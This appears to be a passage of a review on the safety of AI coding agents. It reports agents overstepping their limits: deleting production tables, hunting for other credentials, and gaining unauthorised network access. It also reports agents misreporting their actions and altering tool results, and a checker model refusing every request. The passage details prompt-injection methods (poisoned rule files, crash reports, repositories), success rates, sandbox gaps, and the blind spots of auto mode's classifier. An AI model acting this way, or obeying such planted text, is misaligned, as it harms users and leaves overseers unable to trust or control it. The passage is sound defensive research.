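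This change appeared by the first checkpoint and did not grow afterwards. Its measured size depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average shift of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, while judges from other model families disagreed even about the direction. The questions test the model's tone, not whether it stays within its authority, and stating a preference such as a favourite language doesn't make an agent more likely to take a harmful action such as deleting a database.

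These experiments provide little evidence that agents steadily become less safe over time. None of them measures how often an agent takes a destructive action at different points in a long session, which would be the most direct test.

### When a destructive command is authorised

Researchers need to know what the user authorised before they can count unauthorised actions. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a case in which looking only at the commands would have been misleading. Three developers had turned off approval prompts for their coding agents, and their machines held credentials for production databases. During debugging, two of the agents deleted production tables.

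Unlike the Replit incident, this case involved two temporary tables that the developers had just created and planned to rebuild. A review found that the deletions were authorised, and no production data was lost. A monitor that counted destructive commands would have recorded two failures even though there was no harm. Counting only harm would have missed that nothing in the set-up could distinguish a temporary table from a vital one. Salomon and colleagues, who work at a security company, therefore recommend recording the dangerous combination of permissions whether or not it has caused harm. Their example is anonymised and does not show how common such cases are.

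Researchers can avoid this ambiguity in a benchmark by deciding in advance what the user has authorised, but in real sessions the authorisation is often spread across a conversation. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compensates users if logs prove that an agent broke a promise. Across three sets of test runs, the system caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. When the researchers changed the agents' software to record approvals and other security information as structured data, this rose to 79.8%, while false alarms rose only from 6.7% to 7.4%.

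The agent's own account can't be relied on to supply the missing information. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face that found agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

Exceeding authorised tasks and misreporting actions have also become grounds for withholding a model. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it confirmed "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over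 Safety Concerns*). The two failures are worse together because a user who relies on the agent's report may never learn that it overstepped. The model was also expected to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), which would have given users fewer chances to notice.

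## Instructions hidden in repositories and tool output

In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider tries to mislead an agent by planting instructions in something it will read while working for its user, whereas nobody was trying to mislead the agents that deleted the two databases.

### Why a model can mistake a stranger's text for its user's

Ordinary programs keep instructions and data apart, so a text editor can display a file full of commands without running them. A language model has no such separation. It receives the user's request, the project's files and the output of every tool as a single sequence of tokens, and any part of that sequence can influence what the model writes next, despite the scaffold's role labels.

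An agent needs some of the instructions it finds in files, so telling it to ignore them all wouldn't work. A project's set-up guide may explain how to run the tests, and an error message may name a missing package. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares prompt injection to dynamic code loading, in which a program fetches extra code while running. The paper notes that agents sometimes need such outside influence, since a tool's documentation has to affect how they behave. The model therefore has to judge who probably wrote an instruction and whether following it would help the user, and the text alone may not be enough to judge either.

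Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. Coding agents do both, since they read repositories, issues, documentation and logs, often on a machine that holds credentials, and can run commands there. Text planted in a popular project reaches every agent that opens it, so the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that even an agent checking whether outside code is safe has to read that code, which exposes the agent to any instructions inside.

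### How *Your AI, My Shell* tested two code editors

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often planted text made an agent run an attacker's commands. It tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two widely used coding tools with built-in agents.

The researchers planted the text in rule files, which contain coding standards for the agent to follow. Developers often download these files instead of writing their own, and one public collection has more than 33,000 stars on GitHub. Liu and colleagues took five files from that collection and paired each with a real project of 1,400 to 10,000 lines of code. The five scenarios covered TypeScript, C++, a browser extension and two kinds of Python project.

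They then wrote 314 test instructions, called payloads, and added them to the rule files one at a time. The payloads came from an open-source library that companies use to check whether their security software detects intrusions. They covered 70 known attack techniques, with aims ranging from gathering information about the computer to stealing credentials. The researchers removed any wording that revealed a harmful purpose, which made the test harder for the models because their refusals depend heavily on how malicious a request sounds.

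In the main test, the user asked the agent to refactor the project (reorganise its code without changing what it does) according to the rule file. The editor ran commands without asking for approval. Liu and colleagues ran each test once, with a three-minute limit.

### Commands run and attacks that succeeded

The paper's execution rate is the share of tests in which the agent ran any command, including a harmless one such as listing a folder. Its attack success rate is the share in which the agent ran commands that matched the planted instruction. When Cursor chose the model automatically, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five scenarios.

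For the TypeScript scenario, the paper states that 89% of the payloads led the agent to run commands and that 83.4% of these executions were successful attacks. Taken literally, this would mean that about 74% of all payloads succeeded (0.89 × 0.834). But the paper's own breakdown of the outcomes shows that 83.4% is a share of all 314 payloads:

83.4% successful + 12.1% no commands + 4.5% harmless commands only = 100%.

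These shares correspond to 262, 38 and 14 tests. The agent therefore ran commands in 276 tests, or 88%, and the attack succeeded in 95% of those.

The same breakdown, in per cent, shows how the result changed with the editor and the model:

| Editor and model | Attack succeeded | Harmless commands only | No commands | Attack begun but not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice | 83.4 | 4.5 | 12.1 | 0 |
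| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9 | 11.5 | 13.1 | 1.6 |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1 | 8.0 | 24.8 | 1.9 |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2 | 21.3 | 26.8 | 0.3 |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1 | 44.9 | 11.5 | 2.5 |

An agent's execution rate is a poor guide to how vulnerable it is. Copilot with Gemini ran commands about as often as Cursor did on its automatic setting, but only half as many attacks succeeded. In nearly half of its tests, Copilot ran only harmless commands.

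The percentages for Claude's outcomes in Cursor add up to almost 104%, so at least one of them must be wrong. The paper also gives two different figures for Gemini in Cursor, 73.9% in one place and 76.8% in another.

A program labeled an attack successful if the commands the agent ran at least partially matched the expected ones. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 339 results and found that the program was right 99.1% of the time, and that the agent had fully carried out the intended action in 89.6% of the successful attacks. If that share applies to the highest success rate, 84.1%, the agent fully carried out the intended action in about 75% of all attempts.

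### What the success rate depends on

Gemini was easier to hijack than Claude in Cursor but harder in Copilot, so neither model is more resistant in general. The editors' code is not public, which makes it hard to find out why their results differ.

The wording of the planted text mattered far more than the wording of the user's request. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, the researchers tried five different user requests, and 15 to 19 attacks succeeded with each. When they varied how they presented the payloads, between 0 and 19 succeeded. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the agent is robust or only that the attack was badly written.

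Rule files also give an attacker an unusual advantage, because the agent should follow most of what they contain. In one session, Gemini in Cursor prefaced a planted change to the computer's login settings with "As per your instructions in .cursorrules" (the rule file). The message attributed the attacker's text to the user. It also called the change sensitive and asked the user to review the commands first, which would help only if somebody was watching. The same text might have less effect in a code comment or on a web page, but Liu and colleagues tested only rule files.

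Approval prompts would give users a chance to stop many of these attacks, but not all. In a further test, the agent wrote the harmful operation into the project's own code in 88.2% of cases, so a developer could trigger it just by running the program.

### Injection rates in the 2026 system cards

AI companies now publish the results of prompt injection tests in the system cards for new models. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic used a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses other tools or operates a computer through its screen. Gray Swan collected the attacks from public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked well across different models.

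When the attacker had 15 attempts, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.3% in the coding scenarios, 4.1% in computer use and 1.0% overall. The overall rate for the earlier Claude Opus 5 was 4.8%. Among models from other companies, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest overall rate, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity content redirected requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, in about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs, so the coding result partly reflects that model. The redirection made little difference across the whole benchmark, where one attack succeeded in 1,653 runs handled by Opus 4.8 and four succeeded in 5,471 handled by Fable 5.1. The test did not include the screening for planted instructions that Anthropic's products apply to tool results.

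Claude Opus 5.5 followed later that month. Anthropic reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in one situation. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies this situation as when the instructions are in text that users paste in themselves. Developers often paste error messages and code from websites into a session. The pasted text becomes part of the user's message, so it is labeled as the user's even though someone else wrote it. Training a model to distrust tool output may help little here.

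OpenAI updated its results for the GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions hidden in material the agent processed succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These rates are averages over several test environments, so they aren't specific to coding. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI generated these direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models.

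### Why the rates can't be compared directly

The main 2026 figures come from three different kinds of test:

| Model | Attacks | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Fixed set from competitions | Up to 15 | 0.3% in coding, 1.0% overall |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Fixed set from competitions | Up to 15 | 9.2% overall |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions | Average per attempt | 3.77% overall |
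| Claude Fable 5 | Adapted to the model | 200 per scenario | 0.41% in coding |

The last row comes from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, as reported by Digital Applied (2026). Opus 4.8 had a rate of 2.09% on the same test.

A fixed set of attacks lets researchers give every model the same test, but it can favour models that the attackers never worked on. People in Gray Swan's competitions tailor their attacks to particular models, and those models then tend to do worse on the benchmark. Anthropic therefore leaves those models out of its comparison, which makes it fairer. But Fable 5.1's 0.3% still reflects attacks developed against other models, and attacks tailored to Fable 5.1 might succeed more often.

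Adaptive attackers change their text in response to the model's behaviour. Google argues in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is, and it uses automated methods to make its test attacks as strong as possible. SecurityBrief UK reports that in Google's research, standard defences for Gemini greatly reduced the success of basic attacks but did less well against adaptive ones. One adaptive attack in an email test succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek.

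The number of attempts can change a result just as much. In an earlier Gray Swan test, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, can't convert a single-attempt rate into a rate for many attempts. With p = 0.047, it predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for 100. The gap probably exists because some scenarios are easy to attack while attacks on others almost always fail, so extra attempts help less and less.

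Results also vary with the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a coding test in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. OpenAI warns about the alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same applies to injection tests in which no attack succeeds.

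The 84.1% in *Your AI, My Shell* and the 0.3% for Fable 5.1 don't show how much safer coding agents have become, because they come from tests with different models, editors and attacks. Liu and colleagues also put their payloads in files that agents normally obey. Newer models are probably much more resistant, since Gray Swan's benchmark shows large differences even between recent Claude models. Measuring the improvement would require running the same attacks on old and new agents with the same permissions.

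### Error reports and a clean-looking repository

Two disclosures from 2026 involved content that developers might not expect to contain instructions. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, describes research by Tenet Security, a company that secures AI agents. The instructions were in error reports in Sentry, which collects crash reports from software. When a developer asks an agent to fix the reported errors, the agent reads these reports and can't tell whether a real crash or an attacker produced them.

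Tenet confirmed the weakness on more than 100 real targets and reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Muncaster doesn't specify whether this is a share of targets or of attempts, so it is hard to compare with the other rates. The agents followed the planted instructions even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. This is consistent with the difficulty that set-up guides and error messages pose, because an agent can't fix a reported error without using the report.

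The other disclosure came from 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a clean-looking GitHub repository exposed Claude Code to prompt injection and put credentials at risk. The demonstration doesn't establish how often the attack would work, but it shows that a developer can't rely on a quick look through a repository before letting an agent work on it.

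Attackers can also exploit ordinary software flaws in coding tools without misleading a model. Liu and colleagues mention a flaw in Claude Code that allowed commands to run before the tool had asked whether the user trusted the project. They also found a flaw in a popular open-source agent framework that let attackers run commands without approval, and contributed a fix. Plugin4Shell, from September 2026, was another such flaw. A software update can fix such flaws completely, but until the update arrives, even a model that resists every injection is exposed. Counting them as prompt injections would make models look more vulnerable to injection than they are and would hide the need for ordinary security work on the scaffold.

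### Planted instructions can lose force

A long session can weaken an attack as well as a safeguard. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with general agents on a 20-round task. They planted a simple instruction in a tool's description, telling the agent to use that tool whenever a certain kind of text appeared. The text appeared once in each run, in any round from the second to the last, and they ran the test 20 times for each position.

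The instruction worked less and less often as the task went on. Qwen-2.5-72B followed it in some of the early rounds, but its success rate soon fell to nearly zero. Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model, did not follow it even at the start. Zhou and colleagues think that as the context grows, the model becomes less likely to connect the current text with an instruction from much earlier.

Agents can lose track of their users' rules in a similar way, as Mistral Large 3 did after being told not to use bullet points. A model that forgets earlier instructions in general will forget some harmful ones too, so an attack that loses its effect over time doesn't show that the model recognised it as an attack.

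This doesn't contradict the *AgentLAB* experiment, in which planted instructions succeeded more often with more turns. The attacker there could adapt and try again, whereas Zhou and colleagues left one fixed instruction in place.

This fading doesn't reliably protect users. Zhou and colleagues show that more sophisticated attacks can overcome it, and an instruction has no time to fade if the agent follows it immediately. The experiment also used a single simple set-up rather than real coding sessions. Tests on current coding agents would need to plant the same text at different distances from the point where it takes effect, and check whether the agent still follows its user's rules at the same distances.

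## Automatic approval of actions: Claude Code's auto mode

A planted instruction or an agent's own mistake usually does no damage until the scaffold carries out the resulting tool call, so a check just before the call runs can stop either one. Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each command or file change. Auto mode gives most of this checking to a second model. Anthropic launched it as a research preview in March 2026 and made it available to all users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

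### Approval fatigue

A long session can produce hundreds of approval prompts, most of them for routine commands. Users who approve prompts all day gradually stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users accepted 93% of prompts when that post was written. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%, although users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

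Nearly all the commands may have been safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But by June 2026, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without auto mode, these users' commands would often run with no review.

### How auto mode checks an action

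Auto mode screens what the agent reads as well as what it is about to do. A probe scans files, web pages and command output for text that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. If it finds any, it still passes the content to the agent but adds a warning.

What happens to a tool call depends on its type:

- **Reading and searching.** These actions change nothing, so Claude Code allows them automatically. It also follows narrow permissions that the user has set, such as allowing a code formatter.
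- **Editing files inside the project.** Claude Code allows these edits too, because developers can review and undo them with version control.
- **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, which allows or blocks each one.

In the login repair, the agent could have read and edited the code without involving the classifier, but the classifier would normally have checked the command to run the tests.

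The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before making the final decision. This saves computation because most actions need only the quick check.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't bias the classifier toward approving an action. It removed the tool results because planted instructions usually enter a session through them. If instructions on a web page lead the agent to try to send passwords to a stranger, the classifier can block the transfer without reading the page.

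Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. Including the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. The classifier missed the fewest when given only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

The classifier has more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, weakening security and bypassing review. It is supposed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else. It should also stop an agent that gets a login error and then searches for other credentials, as Cursor's agent did at PocketOS.

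When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running with no user to ask, the session ends.

According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, rules that forbid an action or require the user's approval apply before the classifier runs, so this protection doesn't depend on the classifier's output.

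### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before launch:

| Test set | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

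The second stage cuts false alarms from about one in 12 calls to one in 250, which makes auto mode practical. But it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged.

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions corresponds to nine misses, which is too few for a precise estimate. If p is the true miss rate, the observed rate should usually fall within about two standard errors of it:

|9/52 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/52).

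This holds for values of p from about 9% to 30%, so the classifier could miss as few as one overeager action in eleven or as many as nearly one in three.

This range doesn't include the uncertainty from how Anthropic collected the 52 actions. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no overeager actions that went unnoticed. Unnoticed actions may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

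In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change made the classifier worse overall.

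### A stress test with 81% misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests they wrote to leave the user's authorisation unclear. The requests were to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete old branches (separate lines of work on the same code). Each simulated environment contained targets the agent was allowed to change and similar ones it had to leave alone, such as a colleague's job with nearly the same name.

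An answer key listed the permitted targets for each request. Claude Opus compared the agent's actions with the key, and a person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, took or attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| Route | Actions | Should have been blocked | Allowed anyway | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the classifier | 160 | 91 | 64 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
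| File edits that skip the classifier | 93 | 51 | 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All | 253 | 142 | 115 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

The 81% combines two different problems. More than a third of the actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. The simulated environments kept their lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder, so when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the list. In many real systems, editing a local list wouldn't delete anything, so the test probably exaggerates this problem. The test is more realistic for projects whose configuration files control live systems.

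The 70% is a better measure of the classifier, but Ji and colleagues point out that it still isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's examples came from ordinary work, whereas these requests were deliberately ambiguous. In the broadest ones, the user asks about "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs". The answer key still permits only the user's own jobs, though a reasonable colleague might have read the request differently.

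Ambiguity doesn't fully excuse the classifier's errors, though, because Anthropic's policy is to block actions on targets that the agent has guessed. Auto mode also made little difference to the share of tasks the agent completed safely, which was 32.8%, compared with 29.7% with no permission checks.

### The change to the default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that users who had already chosen another mode keep it unless they agree to switch. Unattended runs started by a program still begin in manual mode and deny any call that needs approval unless a rule or the developer's software approves it.

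Anthropic's main evidence for the change is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected only 6 that auto mode allowed.

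Testers also rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is strong evidence of approval fatigue. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting a live database might do better. The commands were also meant to look dangerous, so 89% is a poor guide to how auto mode handles ambiguous ones.

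Auto mode's block rate did not fall in longer sessions. However, classifiers can miss more dangerous actions in very long transcripts. In a separate test, three leading models missed such actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This supports the change, but users chose which mode to use and may have used the two for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how common serious harm is overall.

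Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After studying some of the successful attacks, Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether a repository is public. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks in Apollo's test that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode now caught about half of those it had previously missed.

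Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For everyday work, there is good evidence that auto mode is safer than a user who approves prompts without reading them, and weaker evidence that it is safer than a user who reads them.

### No successful injections in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

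Zero successes in 720 attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If every attempt were independent, the highest success rate that would still produce no successes at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.4%.

But repeated attempts at one scenario are rarely independent, as the results for Opus 4.5 suggested. If each scenario counts only once, the limit rises to

1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4%.

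The test can therefore rule out a high success rate for attacks like these, but up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

As with Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks tailored to the newer model might succeed more often, since the attackers had tuned their text against the older Claude Opus 4.7. Willison, who had predicted a major security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, wrote in response to the result that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem.

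The test also shows little about what auto mode contributed, because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. With permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts.

### Telling the checker what the user allows

Many of the problems in the stress test arose because the classifier had not been given the relevant rules. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, each with its own automatic checker.

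Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions it reviewed, or 54%. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions, it approved 10 in one run and 16 in another, so the drop from the earlier 70% may not be a real improvement. It also blocked 37% of authorised actions, not much less than the 46% of out-of-scope actions. Codex approved 93% of out-of-scope actions and Qwen Code approved 80%.

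Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results. The researchers then added a statement of the limits to each request, such as allowing the agent to delete only files that belong to the user and to one part of the project. They had the checkers judge the same actions again, with these results in per cent:

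| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before | After | Authorised actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67 | 8 | 42 | 2 |
| Codex | 92 | 20–26 | 10 | 3 |
| Qwen Code | 80 | 20 | 29 | 2 |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas making a checker stricter normally reduces one and increases the other. The statements of limits also helped the agents. In 384 new runs that included them, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action, and the share of tasks that Claude Code left in the correct final state rose from 25% to 94%.

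Using a stronger model as the checker did not have the same effect. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code missed 1 of the 24 actions instead of 10, but only because the model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also blocked 134 of a separate set of 224 authorised actions, up from 23.

Clear limits are also less useful if the checker can't tell what a command affects. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identification number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. When nine models took the same test, stating the limits reduced misses from 58% to 9%, and adding tool results reduced them to 2%. Without stated limits, the tool results didn't help overall. Anthropic's decision to hide tool results from the classifier therefore has a drawback, but Yang and colleagues did not put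 planted instructions in the checker's input, so their results don't show whether the protection against such instructions outweighs it.

The researchers took their statements of the limits from the answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct. Real users would have to think of the limits in advance, and an incomplete statement might help much less.

An organisation can instead write general rules once and use software called a policy gate to check every action against them. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested how much detail such rules need. Beno works at Agent Approve, which is building such a product. The tests used decision models, which answer a set of questions about an action with probabilities rather than text. The models judged 2,643 synthetic tool calls against rules such as "permanently deletes data".

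With a one-sentence definition of each rule, the eight best models detected 85% to 90% of the hazards but interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions. Small error rates add up when a gate checks many rules. If each of 23 rules had an independent false alarm rate of 2.5%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.975²³ ≈ 44%.

Beno then added examples of what each rule covers and what it doesn't. Detection improved in all 23 models tested this way, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. Jev 1.14, the model that Agent Approve chose for its product, detected 98.2% of hazards, up from 89.3%, and unnecessarily interrupted 12 of 252 harmless actions, down from 77. On scenarios written after the first experiments, detection improved in 22 of the 23 models.

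The strongest models did about as well when the examples used general descriptions instead of naming specific commands, so they weren't just matching words. A company may therefore not need to list every dangerous command. But a gate does need to read the whole action. Truncating actions longer than about 16,000 characters lowered detection by 9 to 39 points in 19 of 21 models, although this test used only 20 actions.

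The gains may be smaller in practice because language models wrote and labelled the tool calls. The labels also followed a detailed rulebook, so a model given only the short definition could lose points for a narrower but reasonable reading of the rule. Beno did not test whether the gates withstand deliberate attacks.

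## Sandboxes, narrower permissions and training

Auto mode's classifier sometimes misjudges an action. Developers can reduce the damage by limiting what the agent is able to do, whatever it decides. They can also train the model to make better decisions.

More capable models still need limits. Anthropic observes that they make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions nobody had thought to write down.

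### Limits on a database migration

Suppose a company stores each customer's address as one piece of text and wants separate fields for the street, city and postcode. It asks a coding agent to write a migration, a program that restructures a database and moves the existing data into the new structure. The agent reads the ticket and the code, writes the program and tests it on a copy of the database. An engineer then runs it on the live database, where its last step deletes the old address field.

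The agent might change the live database instead of the copy, as Replit's agent did. It might find a more powerful credential and use it, as Cursor's agent did at PocketOS. A comment on the ticket might contain planted instructions to send customer records to a stranger. Or the program might have a bug that loses some of the addresses.

A sandbox restricts which files the agent can open and which machines it can contact. Software outside the model enforces these limits, so they still apply when planted text misleads the model. Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), points out that neither a user nor the model nor an attacker can leak credentials from a sandbox that never contained them.

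Short-lived credentials expire soon after the task and give access only to what the task needs. For agents that can reach production databases, Salomon and colleagues recommend read-only access by default, temporary extra rights when a task requires them, and a separate approval before any change to the database's structure. They also recommend that the company retest every affected set-up, because an agent that has stopped sending dangerous commands may still be able to send one. Their position paper doesn't measure how much harm these steps prevent.

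Backups need to be in a place that the agent's credentials can't reach, unlike the recent ones at PocketOS.

The last row of this table covers designs that stop untrusted text from adding steps to the agent's plan.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| File and network isolation | Contact with the live database, and sending records to an outside server | Damage to the test copy, and a faulty program that an engineer later runs on the live database |
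| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Using the agent's own credential on other databases or after the task | Mistakes within the permitted time and database, and use of a stronger credential found in a file |
| Backups out of reach | Permanent loss of most of the data | Downtime, loss of changes since the last backup, and leaked records |
| Keeping untrusted text out of the plan | Extra steps requested by a planted comment | A bad plan for an honest request, and false information in the ticket |

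Only the backups help much against a bug in the migration, because the company asked for that program and will run it with full permissions.

### Gaps in the boundary

Some sandboxes have a similar weakness because files the agent writes inside them can have effects outside. In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security reported seven findings affecting Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. In many cases, the agent stayed within its limits and wrote a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on.

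Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws in their tools, and OpenAI paid the researchers a reward. Techzine reports that another flaw, shared by Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, has also been fixed. Google rated the two flaws in Antigravity as hard to exploit and did not patch them. Pillar replies that an attack only requires a developer to trust a malicious repository. This objection is fair because developers often open unfamiliar repositories, and a harmful one can look clean.

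A set-up error can also leave a sandbox open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. Such incidents were therefore very rare in its testing, but most of the transcripts probably came from runs with working isolation, so the search is weak evidence of how models behave when isolation fails.

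### Separating the plan from the data

Network limits can stop an agent from sending records to a stranger, but planted text can still redirect the agent's work inside the sandbox. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which prevents this by dividing the work between two models.

In the migration, a planning model would see only the engineer's request. It would write a short program to read the ticket, extract the names of the new fields, create them in the test copy and email a summary to the reviewer. Another model, with no tools, would read the ticket and return the field names. If someone planted a comment asking for a copy of the customer table, the program would not send one, because it has no step for doing so.

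The comment could still supply a false email address for the reviewer. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and checks it against a policy before each tool call. A policy could block emails to an address that came from an untrusted source. If the comment gave a wrong field name instead, the agent might well use it.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The gap could be larger in programming, because AgentDojo consists mostly of office tasks such as handling email and payments, where a model can often plan before it reads anything. A coding agent usually has to see the code and the error messages before it can plan its next step.

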